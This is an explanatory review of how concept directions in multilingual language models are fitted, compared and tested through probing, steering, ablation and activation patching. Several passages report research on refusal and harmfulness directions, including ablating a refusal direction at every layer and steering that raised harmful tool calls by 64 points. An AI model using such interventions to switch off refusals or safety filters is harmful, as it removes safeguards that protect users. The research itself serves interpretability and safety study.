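# Shared and language-specific parts of concept directions in multilingual language models

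## How a concept direction is found and tested

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and most current models do this in dozens of languages. While a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers. For some concepts, such as whether a statement is true or whether a film review is positive, these lists differ in a consistent way between examples with the concept and examples without it. This difference is a direction in a high-dimensional space. Researchers can use the direction to detect the concept in the model, or to push the model's output towards or away from the concept. Much of the early work used English text. Researchers studying multilingual models test whether a direction fitted on English sentences also works for Spanish or Yoruba ones and, where it works only partly, which part the languages share.

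This section illustrates the methods with two statements, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and their Spanish translations, "París está en Francia" and "París está en Japón".

### From a sentence to an activation

A tokenizer first cuts a text such as "Paris is in France." into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, then updates these vectors through a stack of layers, often thirty or more. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every layer adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. At any depth, this total is the token's embedding plus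 the outputs of all earlier layers. A token's activation at a given layer is this total, a vector of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta.

There is no reason to expect any one of the 4,096 numbers to mean something by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions rather than meaningful coordinates.

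The result depends on which token's activation researchers read. Information flows only forwards through the text, so the activation at "Paris" is identical in the two English statements. The activations can first differ at the country name, but there they also reflect which country is named. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used true and false statements of this kind. At the last word, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether true or false, so Marks and Tegmark read the activations at the full stop instead.

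The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which all concepts work this way, from a weak one, in which some do. The strong version is false, since language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has many supporting examples but is hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, concept and dataset. They give the example of a small model trained on the board game Othello, where a linear classifier could recover whether a stone was black or white only 62–75% of the time, but whether it was "mine" or "yours" 99% of the time.

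### Two ways to fit a direction

The simplest method takes the mean activation of the examples with the concept and subtracts the mean of those without it:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

This is the difference-of-means direction. To see it at work, imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers, with the invented values below.

| Statement | Activation at the full stop | First coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. (true) | (6, 1) | 6 |
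| Paris is in Japan. (false) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| París está en Francia. (true) | (11, 7) | 11 |
| París está en Japón. (false) | (7, 4) | 7 |

With one statement per class, each mean is that statement's activation. The English direction is (6, 1) − (1, 1) = (5, 0), and the Spanish direction is (11, 7) − (7, 4) = (4, 3). A single pair is not enough, because (5, 0) might represent truth or only the mention of France instead of Japan. Adding "Tokyo is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in France" would cancel out the difference in country. Real datasets contain hundreds of such statements so that everything except the concept averages out.

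The Spanish and English activations also have different averages, (9, 5.5) and (3.5, 1). The shift from English to Spanish, (5.5, 4.5), is the language offset. Subtracting one class mean from the other cancels this offset as long as both classes are in the same language. If all the true statements were in English and all the false ones in Spanish, the "truth" direction would mostly measure the language.

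The other method is to train a probe, a simple classifier on the activations. The usual kind is logistic regression, which computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w a list of weights, b a constant and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for true statements and low for false ones. The weights w then serve as the concept direction.

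A difference of means shows where the classes lie relative to each other, while a probe is trained to find the weights that separate them most reliably, so the two methods can give different directions. Suppose that longer sentences have higher values on both coordinates of a two-dimensional activation, by equal amounts, and that truth affects only the first. The difference of means then points along the first coordinate, (1, 0). A probe does better with weights near (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the effect of length, even though that coordinate carries no information about truth. In the standard idealised case, the best weights are exactly Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance within the classes, which describes how the activations vary for reasons other than the concept.

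Yao, Li and Liu (2026) describe the distinction more abstractly in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A difference of means is a displacement, while a set of probe weights is a rule for reading activations, so they change differently when the units change. If we double the first coordinate of every activation, the first entry of the displacement also doubles, but the first probe weight must be halved to keep the probe's output the same.

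### Cosine similarity and AUROC

To compare two directions, researchers normally use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones, regardless of their lengths. The English direction (5, 0) and the Spanish direction (4, 3) have a dot product of 20 and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 20 / (5 × 5) = 0.8.

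Whether a cosine of 0.8 is high depends on the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d. In two dimensions that is 0.71, so the toy result is unremarkable. In 4,096 dimensions it is about 0.016, so even a cosine of 0.3 would be about 19 times the typical value for random directions. A cosine near zero is weak evidence that a model represents two concepts separately, because almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space would have one.

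A cosine above chance is still weak evidence that two directions are related, because activations in real models tend to lie in a narrow cone (anisotropy), which can make unrelated vectors look similar. Directions for the same concept can also differ within one language. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, fitted directions for the same behaviours with seven types of English prompt, and the resulting vectors pointed in distinctly different directions but worked about equally well. An English–Spanish cosine below 1 may therefore not reflect a difference between the languages. A fairer baseline than chance or 1 is the cosine between two English directions estimated from different prompts or sentences.

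A test of whether a direction detects the concept starts from a score for each example, usually h · v. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one:

AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋)

with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The last column of the table holds the scores along the English direction, scaled to length one. Within Spanish the true statement scores 11 and the false one 7, so the AUROC is 1, and by this measure cross-lingual transfer is perfect. But a user who sets the threshold on English would put it at 3.5, halfway between 6 and 1. Both Spanish statements lie above that, and the English probe labels "París está en Japón" true. Pooling the languages exposes the problem, because the false Spanish statement (7) outscores the true English one (6), and the AUROC falls to 0.75.

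This is a calibration failure, because the same score means different things in the two languages. Here the language offset causes it, and the direction still ranks examples correctly within each language. Two studies of the same activations could therefore reach opposite conclusions about transfer if one reported AUROC within each language and the other reported accuracy at a fixed English threshold.

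### Steering and ablation

A good score shows that the information is present in the activations. It does not show that the model makes any use of it. For that, researchers change the activations during a run and watch the output. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αv

Adding the English direction with α = 1 moves "Paris is in Japan" from (1, 1) to (6, 1), the position of "Paris is in France". The same push moves "París está en Japón" from (7, 4) to (12, 4), which is closer to its true counterpart at (11, 7) but does not reach it. In a real model, the test is whether the push changes the output, for instance whether the model now labels the false statement true.

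Pushing harder along a direction changes the concept more but also disturbs everything else. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore measured how far each intervention shifted the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences, and compared directions only at strengths where this shift was equal. Braun notes that steering that works on average often has no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on particular examples. In tests on 36 datasets, steering was more reliable where the differences between individual positive and negative examples pointed the same way.

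Ablation removes the direction instead of adding it. With u as the direction scaled to length one,

h′ = h − (h · u)u

so that nothing of the activation is left along u. Ablating the English direction (1, 0) sends both English statements to (0, 1), and no later layer could tell them apart. The Spanish statements become (0, 7) and (0, 4). They are still 3 units apart, along a line that the English direction does not cover.

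The vector's length and sign affect steering but not ablation, which depends only on the line the vector lies on. Researchers also apply the two in different places. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the direction behind a model's refusal of harmful requests. They add it at a single layer but ablate it at every layer and every token.

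Ablation needs a control, because removing any direction might do damage. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing an emotional-valence direction lowered the accuracy of a sentiment classifier in three models, while removing random directions as a control did not. The classifier was separate from the model and read its activations, so the result concerns what the activations contain, not what the model does with that information. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) examined the model's own answers in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* and found that ablating the sentiment direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy in classifying film reviews.

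These interventions also show how much the choice between a probe and a difference of means matters in practice. Sometimes it matters little, as in the first layer of GPT-2 small, where Tigges and colleagues found a cosine of 0.991 between the sentiment directions from the two methods. This may be because they had fitted both on adjectives in a fixed template, where little besides sentiment varied.

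Sadeghi and Becker used more varied text and three newer models. Their best probes for truthfulness and sentiment reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the plain difference of means. The best probe had only 21–64% as much effect as the difference of means when steering towards truthful answers, but the two steered sentiment about equally well.

Marks and Tegmark found something similar when they measured the effect of steering on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements as confidently true. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, a difference-of-means direction fitted on statements about cities scored 0.77, while a logistic-regression direction scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55. So even if a probe transfers well to Spanish, steering with the same direction may not.

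### What a second language adds

A comparison between languages needs the same content in each, or differences in topic will be mistaken for differences in language. Parallel data provides this content. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) introduced the best-known collection, FLORES-200, which contains versions in 204 languages of 3,001 sentences from English-language Wikimedia projects. Professional translators translated the sentences, and separate reviewers who were native speakers of the target language assessed the translations. The collection continues under the name FLORES+, according to *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025).

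Human translations also contain errors. FLORES translations needed a quality score of at least 90 out of 100 to be accepted, and *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024) fixes errors in the Hausa, Northern Sotho, Zulu and Xitsonga portions.

FLORES sentences are suitable for measuring the language offset, but they have no labels for truth or harmfulness. A study of a particular concept therefore usually has to translate a labelled English dataset, and machine translation is the cheap way to do it. Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to translate their English prompts into 13 languages, then translated them back and compared the results with the originals. Machine translation is harmless for the Paris statements, but in a language that the system handles badly, a garbled sentence may lose the concept. The experimenter will then see a weak or misaligned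 direction and may wrongly attribute it to the model.

Such languages often have little text online. Researchers commonly estimate how much text a model has seen in a language from that language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) lists the shares for the European Union's official languages. English has 43.8%, German 5.3%, Spanish 4.6%, Swedish 0.68%, Latvian 0.09% and Maltese 0.004%. The paper's totals for high-, medium- and low-resource languages match cutoffs of 1% and 0.1%.

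These boundaries are conventions. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) also uses a cut-off of 0.1%, but as a share of websites, and stresses that there is no agreed cut-off. By that measure, Hindi is a low-resource language even though it has some 350 million native speakers.

The shares are rough because Common Crawl's language detector recognises only 160 languages and misses thousands of others, and because developers filter and reweight the archive before training on it. But the shares differ so much that their order is mostly reliable. Spanish has about a tenth of the English share and Maltese about a ten-thousandth, so both languages in the Paris example are in the top tier.

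## What it means for two languages to share a direction

In the Paris example, the English truth direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the Spanish one and ranks the Spanish statements correctly, but the English threshold does not separate the true Spanish statements from the false ones. Whether the two languages share a truth direction therefore depends on which of these three tests we use. Splitting each activation into parts shows why the tests can give different results.

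### The parts of an activation

Let h(c, ℓ) be the mean activation of the examples of class c (here, true or false) in language ℓ. It is the sum of four parts:

h(c, ℓ) = m + s(c) + o(ℓ) + i(c, ℓ)

The overall mean m is the average activation over all classes and languages. The concept effect s(c) is the average for class c over all languages, minus m. The language offset o(ℓ) is the average for language ℓ over all classes, minus m. The interaction i(c, ℓ) is the remaining part, which is how the concept's effect depends on the language. In *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, Mathewson (2026) split activations this way for 101 basic words in 135 languages in Meta's NLLB-200 translation model. For isolated words, the concept effect, language offset and interaction each accounted for at least a quarter of the variance.

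For "París está en Francia", the parts are

(11, 7) = (6.25, 3.25) + (2.25, 0.75) + (2.75, 2.25) + (−0.25, 0.75)

English has the same offset with the opposite sign, because the offset here runs from the overall mean and not from English to Spanish.

In a difference of means within one language, m and o(ℓ) cancel:

v(ℓ) = [s(true) − s(false)] + [i(true, ℓ) − i(false, ℓ)]

The first bracket is (4.5, 1.5) in both languages. The second is (0.5, −1.5) in English and (−0.5, 1.5) in Spanish. Adding the brackets gives the same directions as before, (5, 0) for English and (4, 3) for Spanish. So an interaction can rotate a direction, but a language offset cannot, however large it is. With only two languages, the interactions are always equal and opposite, so we would need more languages to tell whether English or Spanish is the unusual one.

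The offset does move the threshold. Along a unit direction u, the midpoint between the two classes in language ℓ is u · (m + o(ℓ)), so it shifts by u · (o(Spanish) − o(English)) from English to Spanish. For the English direction (1, 0), this shift is 5.5, which moves the best threshold from 3.5 to 9. The shift of 4.5 in the second coordinate doesn't affect the scores, because only the part of the offset along u matters.

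A limited embedding space can hold many languages without interactions. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) prove this in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* by constructing a space in which each vector is a concept vector with a language vector appended in separate dimensions. Subtracting one concept from another within a language then gives the same result in every language. The number of extra dimensions grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages, and about 30 would be enough for 7,000 languages. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a space, but it suggests that where interactions appear, the cause is more likely to be the training or the data than too few dimensions.

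### Five meanings of "shared"

Researchers who report that two languages share a direction may be making any of five claims.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Parallel directions | The directions fitted in the two languages have a cosine near 1 |
| Equal length | The class means are equally far apart in both languages |
| Equal threshold | The same cutoff on the score works best in both languages |
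| Transfer of ranking | One language's direction gives a high AUROC within the other |
| Transfer of causal effect | Steering or ablation with one language's direction changes the output in the other |

Each claim in the table can hold while the next one fails. For example, suppose the English harmfulness direction is scaled to length one, and English prompts score 0 along it if they are harmless and 4 if they are harmful, so the threshold is 2.

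Suppose that the direction in a second language is parallel to the English one, but harmless prompts score 1 and harmful ones 3, making it half as long. Moving a harmless prompt 4 units along the direction takes it exactly to the harmful position in English, but overshoots by 2 in the second language. A direction can also be longer in another language than in English and point a different way. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the direction from role-playing to a model's default assistant behaviour in 31 languages. The Chinese direction was the longest (28.25, against 23.17 for English), but its cosine with the English one was only 0.62.

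Now suppose that the two directions are parallel and equally long, but every score in the second language is 3 lower. Harmless prompts score −3 and harmful ones 1. The AUROC is still 1, but all the scores are below 2, so the English threshold labels every prompt harmless. If half of the prompts are harmful, accuracy is 50%, and a safety filter using this threshold would miss every harmful prompt. Moving the threshold to −1 restores perfect accuracy. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) measured a downward shift of this kind in low-resource languages.

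Refitting a detector's threshold mainly helps when its scores have shifted. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, simulated two ways a detector can degrade. Shifting all scores by a constant left AUROC unchanged but lowered accuracy at the old threshold from 0.735 to 0.550. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17–37% of the loss when the signal became weaker relative to the noise.

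Full calibration, where a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance in every language, is harder to achieve than a common threshold. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model began to answer, whether it would solve a maths problem. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, the English probe had an average AUROC of 0.729 in nine other languages, close to the 0.758 of probes trained in each language. But its predicted success rates were off by 0.125 on average, compared with 0.031 for the probes trained in each language.

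Language offsets can make the same score mean different things in two languages, but so can differences in accuracy. Qwen3-4B solved 72% of the problems in English and 15% in Swahili. At a score that is equally common among right and wrong answers, the chance of a right answer is the overall success rate. That score would therefore mean a 72% chance in English and a 15% chance in Swahili, even if right answers had the same distribution of scores in both languages and wrong answers did too. *Shared Doubt* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. The ranking of answers by confidence got worse with linguistic distance, while calibration depended more on the model's accuracy in each language.

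A common threshold does not guarantee a good ranking either. Suppose the second language's direction has the same length as the English one, 4, but a cosine of only 0.05 with it. The class means are then 0.2 apart along the English direction, say at 1.9 and 2.1. The best threshold is still 2, but if scores within each class have a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC is 0.56, barely above chance.

Finally, ranking can transfer without any causal effect. Suppose harmful content in the second language raises two coordinates together, but later layers use only one of them to decide whether to refuse. If the English direction is the other coordinate, it ranks prompts perfectly, but adding it does not change whether the model refuses. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how Llama-3.1-8B handles conflicting instructions, reports a similar result within a single language. The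 direction that best separated the classes steered poorly and caused refusals and repetition, whereas the average of four separate probes steered well.

Steering can also work when probing fails. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained probes to detect subject–verb agreement errors in 17 languages. In Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, the probes did no better than chance even on their own language. Yet the directions from all 17 languages, including these four, steered the model in other languages more effectively on average than random directions of the same size.

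A high cosine also does not reliably predict the size of a causal effect. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) fitted directions for harmful tool calls, such as filtering job applicants by neighbourhood, in five languages. Of their three smaller models, Ministral-3-8B had the most closely aligned directions (mean cosine 0.90) but the smallest steering effects, partly because the researchers had to keep the steering weak to protect ordinary tool use. The directions in Qwen3.5-9B were less aligned, but steering with another language's direction raised the rate of harmful calls by 64 percentage points, about as much as steering with the language's own direction (59 points).

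### Why an average over languages can work better

Most real directions are probably neither fully shared nor fully separate. A simple model of the cases in between gives each language a direction of length one, made of two components:

u(ℓ) = √a · g + √(1 − a) · e(ℓ)

Here g and e(ℓ) are unit vectors along the shared component and the component specific to language ℓ, and a is the fraction of the squared length that is shared. If every e(ℓ) is orthogonal to g and to the other languages' e, then two languages' directions overlap only along g, and their cosine is exactly a. For example, if the shared component holds 0.75 of the squared length, the directions for any two languages have a cosine of 0.75.

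Now average the directions of k other languages. The shared components all point the same way and keep their length, √a. The language-specific ones point in different directions and partly cancel, leaving a combined length of √((1 − a)/k). The cosine between this average and the native direction of a language outside the pool is therefore

cos = a / √(a + (1 − a)/k)

With a = 0.75 and ten languages, this is 0.75 / √0.775 ≈ 0.85. Adding more languages raises it only slightly, toward a limit of √0.75 ≈ 0.87.

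For a language without labelled data, a pooled direction should be a better substitute than the direction of any single other language, because its cosine with the language's own direction is 0.85 rather than 0.75. Pooling could even work better than the language's own direction, for example if the model's output depends only on the shared component g. The pooled direction has a cosine of 0.98 with g, compared with 0.87 for the language's own direction, so a push of the same size along the pooled direction moves the activation about 14% further along g.

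Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this almost directly in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*. They steered four models towards metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in six languages. For each language, they compared three directions of equal length: the language's own ("native") direction, the average of the other languages' directions, and the residual of the native direction after removing the part along that average. The average did at least as well as the native direction in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and language, and the residual did worse than the native direction in all 24. But the average was clearly worse than the native direction for Bengali in every model, so the model's output there cannot depend on the shared component alone.

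The model also assumes that a is the same for every language and that the language-specific components have nothing in common. Neither assumption holds exactly. In the experiments by Bonás and colleagues, the cosine between the Spanish and Portuguese directions was 0.83–0.95, depending on the language model, while the cosine between the English and Hindi directions was 0.41–0.82. Related languages evidently share something that others lack, and averaging the directions of mostly Romance languages would retain it.

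The model fits better if a, the shared component's fraction of a direction's squared length, can differ between languages. The cosine between two languages is then √(a₁a₂). In the data from Yoo and colleagues, the 29 languages other than English and Chinese had a mean cosine of 0.785 with each other and 0.509 with Chinese. This implies that a is about 0.79 in a typical language and only a third in Chinese. The cosine between English and Chinese could then be at most 0.57, even if the English direction consisted entirely of the shared component. The measured value was 0.62, so the English and Chinese directions must also share something outside the component common to all the languages.

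### Correcting for estimation noise

So far we have treated the directions as exact, but in practice each one is estimated from a limited number of examples and contains random error. The errors of two separate estimates are almost orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions, so they lower the cosine by making both vectors longer without making them overlap more.

The size of the effect depends on each estimate's reliability r, the expected cosine between it and a second estimate from the same number of fresh examples in the same language. To a good approximation,

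true cosine = observed cosine / √(r₁ r₂)

Suppose the English direction has a reliability of 0.9, the second language's direction has a reliability of 0.4, and their observed cosine is 0.45. The corrected cosine is 0.45 / √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.75, so the direction is three-quarters shared, although the observed cosine made it look mostly language-specific.

Researchers often estimate reliability by splitting one dataset in half and comparing the two resulting directions. This underestimates reliability because each direction is computed from only half of the examples. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) corrects for this in correlations with the Spearman–Brown formula, r = 2r½ / (1 + r½), where r½ is the agreement between halves. An agreement of 0.25 between halves corresponds to a reliability of 0.4.

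For a difference of means, Varshney gives the expected cosine between halves as about

1 / (1 + 4d / (nρ²))

where n is the number of examples per class in the whole dataset, d is the number of dimensions, and ρ is the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation along a single dimension. With 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, ρ was between 33 and 61 depending on the layer, and the halves agreed at 0.98–0.99. If ρ were 10, the same number of prompts would give only 0.81. So if a model separates the classes less clearly in a low-resource language, the direction there will be noisier and its cosine with English lower, even if the true direction is identical.

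Some cosines between languages stay low even after correcting for noise. Yoo and colleagues repeated their extraction and found an agreement of 0.969 between two English runs and 0.886 between two Swahili runs. The cosine between English and Swahili was 0.378, and the correction raises it only to 0.41. But repeating the extraction would not reveal an error present in both runs, such as a mistranslated prompt.

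The correction can also be too large, because it assumes that the errors in the two languages are independent. With parallel data, both directions come from the same sentences, so an unrepresentative choice of sentences shifts both the same way. It is safer to fit the English direction on one half of the sentences and the other language's direction on the other half. If the corrected cosine is well above 1, the reliabilities are too uncertain to be useful.

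Pooling has a second advantage when estimates are noisy. If a = 0.75 again and every language has a reliability of 0.5, a native estimate has a cosine of only √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with the true native direction. Averaging ten other languages cancels much of their noise along with their language-specific components, and the average has a cosine of 0.80 with the true native direction. The pooled direction is then better even if the language-specific component matters as much as the shared one. Aziz and colleagues found this pattern for harmfulness. When only a few labelled prompts were available in a low-resource language, using them to set a threshold for a direction pooled from ten high-resource languages usually worked better than using them to fit a new direction.

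### Evidence that would refute each claim

The claim that two languages share a direction would be wrong if probes worked well within each language but were at chance on the other, if the noise-corrected cosine were no higher than between unrelated concepts, and if steering with the other language's direction had no more effect than a random push of the same size. The probes have to work within each language first, because a probe that cannot detect agreement errors in Hindi will not detect them in English either, whatever the two languages share. In Rahbar's experiment, transfer between languages fell with linguistic distance (correlation −0.66), but the four languages where the probe failed on its own data were among the five most distant. Without those four, the correlation was −0.47, though some of that weakening may only reflect the narrower range of distances.

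A direction may transfer between languages because it captures a concept other than the intended one. When Liu and colleagues used averages built from the wrong categories of figurative language, the intended category still became more frequent. Their positive examples were figurative sentences and their negative examples were image captions, so some of what the languages share may be a general literary style. The case for a shared metaphor direction is stronger if that direction outperforms irony and idiom directions from the same languages.

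To refute the claim that a direction has a language-specific component, a study would have to show that directions from different languages agree as closely as repeated estimates within one language. The residual left after removing the shared component should also fail to classify new examples in its own language and steer no better than a random vector. The residuals in the figurative-language experiments seem to have some effect, since they raised the rate of the intended category above the unsteered rate in 52 of 88 combinations of model, language and category. If an English threshold fails in another language, that is not evidence of a language-specific direction, because an offset alone can cause the failure.

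Both kinds of claim also depend on counting independent observations correctly. Seventeen languages form 272 ordered pairs, but each language appears in 32 of them, so the pairs are not independent. When Rahbar treated them as independent, steering appeared to work less well between distant languages, with a p-value of 0.0006. The p-value rose to 0.155 when the 17 languages were the units of analysis.

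## Evidence for a shared concept space in the middle layers

Concept directions from two languages can overlap only if the model represents the concept similarly in both. A common hypothesis is that the early layers convert the words of each language into a representation of their meaning, the middle layers process that representation in much the same way whatever the language, and the late layers convert the result into words of the output language. If this is right, the shared component of a concept direction should be largest in the middle layers.

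Researchers have tested the hypothesis on the meanings of ordinary words and on grammar, mostly by copying or editing part of a model's computation and recording how the output changes.

### Copying a concept from one prompt into another

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a source prompt and copies an activation from that run into a run on a target prompt. If the target run then outputs something that only the source prompt could have supplied, the copied activation must have carried that information. Patching replaces the whole activation, so the researcher doesn't have to fit a direction first.

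In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied this method to word translation in Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model that Meta trained mostly on English text. Each prompt gives five example translations in a fixed format, such as English: "computer" - Français: "ordinateur", followed by a sixth word without its translation. If the sixth word is "cloud", the next token should be the beginning of "nuage".

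In the main experiment, the source prompt was for translating a German word into Italian, and the target prompt was for translating a French word into Chinese. The two words had different meanings, such as "book" in the source and "lemon" in the target. Dumas and colleagues looked at four possible answers from the patched model, which were "book" and "lemon" in Italian and in Chinese. For each answer, they added up the probabilities of the first tokens of all the translations listed in a multilingual dictionary.

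The experiment used 200 pairs of source and target prompts. For each pair, it replaced the target prompt's last-token activation after a given layer with the source prompt's last-token activation after the same layer, then ran the remaining layers normally. It repeated this for each layer in turn.

| Layer of the copy | Most likely output | What the copied activation carried |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | lemon, in Chinese | neither the output language nor the concept |
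| 12 to about 16 | lemon, in Italian | the output language |
| About 17 to 31 | book, in Italian | the output language and the concept |

In the early layers, the activation at the last token holds little beyond the format of the prompt, so replacing it changes nothing. From layer 12, it specifies the output language, so replacing it changes that language from Chinese to Italian. The concept reaches the last token a few layers later, from the French word for lemon, which the replacement leaves untouched. From about layer 17, the copied activation also contains the concept "book".

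The output language and the concept therefore reach the last token at different layers, in an order that depends on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

The table does not show that the concept is independent of language, because the model might store a German version of "book" and translate it with a step specific to one language pair. Dumas and colleagues tested this by moving the copy to an earlier position, the last token of the word to be translated. They replaced the activation at the French word for "lemon" with the one at the German word for "book", at a starting layer and all later ones. When the starting layer was between 0 and 15, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" with high probability. Starting at a later layer was too late, because the prompt's last token had already collected the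 concept.

In the key version of the experiment, Dumas and colleagues wrote five source prompts for the same concept, with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and five different output languages. They averaged the five activations at the concept word and replaced the French word's activation with the average. This made the correct Chinese word more likely than using the activation from a single source prompt did.

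The four-part split from the Paris example shows why this matters when the classes are word meanings instead of true and false. Averaging over languages keeps the concept effect at full length, while the interactions partly cancel, as the language-specific components do in a pooled direction. If the late layers use the concept effect, averaging should do no harm and may help by removing noise.

Averaging the representations of "book" across languages made the correct Chinese word more likely. If the representations in German and Russian had nothing in common, the average would be a blend of five weakened codes, and no translation step for a particular pair of languages would receive its normal input. The correct word should then become less likely. Averaging several prompts with the same two languages did not produce this gain, so the gain comes from combining languages rather than from averaging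 itself.

This argument depends on the assumption that a language-bound system would fail when given the average of five activations. Such a system could in principle still work if each translation step responded in proportion to its own fifth of the input and all five favoured the same Chinese word. But the examples in the target prompt were translations from French, and none of the five averaged activations came from a French word. A language-bound system would also need 90 translation steps for ten languages, one for each ordered pair, while a system with a shared representation would need only ten, one for each output language.

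The result in Llama 2 7B means that the later layers do not need these interactions to translate common words. It does not show that the interactions are absent, and Mathewson found large ones in a translation model. The same gain from averaging appeared in six other models, including Llama 2 70B, which is much larger, and Aya 23 8B, which was trained specifically to be multilingual.

The averaged representation is useful beyond translation. When Dumas and colleagues inserted it into a prompt for a dictionary definition, the model produced definitions about as close to the reference definitions as when the prompt contained the word itself. Averages over several languages worked slightly better than activations from one.

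All the definitions were for picturable words from a basic English vocabulary list, such as "ant" and "apple". Dumas and colleagues note that they did not test words specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Unlike word meanings, truth and harmfulness are properties of whole statements or requests. A shared representation of "lemon" makes a shared truth direction more plausible, but a model could still combine shared word meanings in language-specific ways.

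### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Patching a whole activation moves everything at one position together. To separate the parts, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's feed-forward steps with a large set of simpler units called features. A feature reads the activation h at one layer:

z = max(0, w · h + b)

A feature is zero unless the activation lies far enough along the direction w. When active, it contributes to the feed-forward output of its own layer and later ones. Training penalises the number of active features, so only a few are active at a time, and many of them respond to something recognisable, such as words for small size. Researchers can trace which features contributed to a particular output word.

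Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the results of applying this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, as it completed the sentence 'The opposite of "small" is' in English, French and Chinese. Three groups of features contributed to the answer, representing the operation (finding an opposite), the concept (smallness) and the language of the prompt. The features for smallness and opposites were largely the same in all three languages, and together they activated features for largeness. The language features then helped to select "large", "grand" or the Chinese equivalent.

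The overlap was substantial but incomplete. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 contributed enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams of the computation.

The researchers tested each group by replacing its features with others:

| Features replaced | Replacement | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Operation: opposite | Synonym, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
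| Concept: small | Hot, from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language of the prompt | Another language | The opposite of "small" in that other language |

Replacing the operation or the concept directly tests cross-lingual transfer, because the replacement features came from English. They still worked in French and Chinese. But the synonym features had to be about four times as active as in a normal prompt before the answer changed, so they are probably only part of the mechanism. The required strength was similar in all three languages, which suggests that the French and Chinese computations use the English-derived features about as much as the English one does.

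To test whether this holds beyond antonyms, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics and their French and Chinese translations, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If 300 features were active in English, 250 in French and 150 in both, the score would be 150 / 400 = 0.375. Features for commas or quotation marks would overlap even between unrelated texts, so they compared this score with the score for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. The scores can still depend on the length of the texts.

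Translations shared the most features in the middle layers and few at either end, as the three-stage hypothesis predicts. Anthropic also reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially clear between Chinese and the two European languages, which use a different script. Larger models may rely less on similar spelling, which would explain this, but two models are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences between them.

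A transcoder is a trained approximation, and it might exaggerate the sharing. It has a limited number of features and is penalized for using many at once, so training favors one feature that serves three languages over three separate ones. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by tracing the same kind of computation through the model's own neurons, the individual units inside the feed-forward steps.

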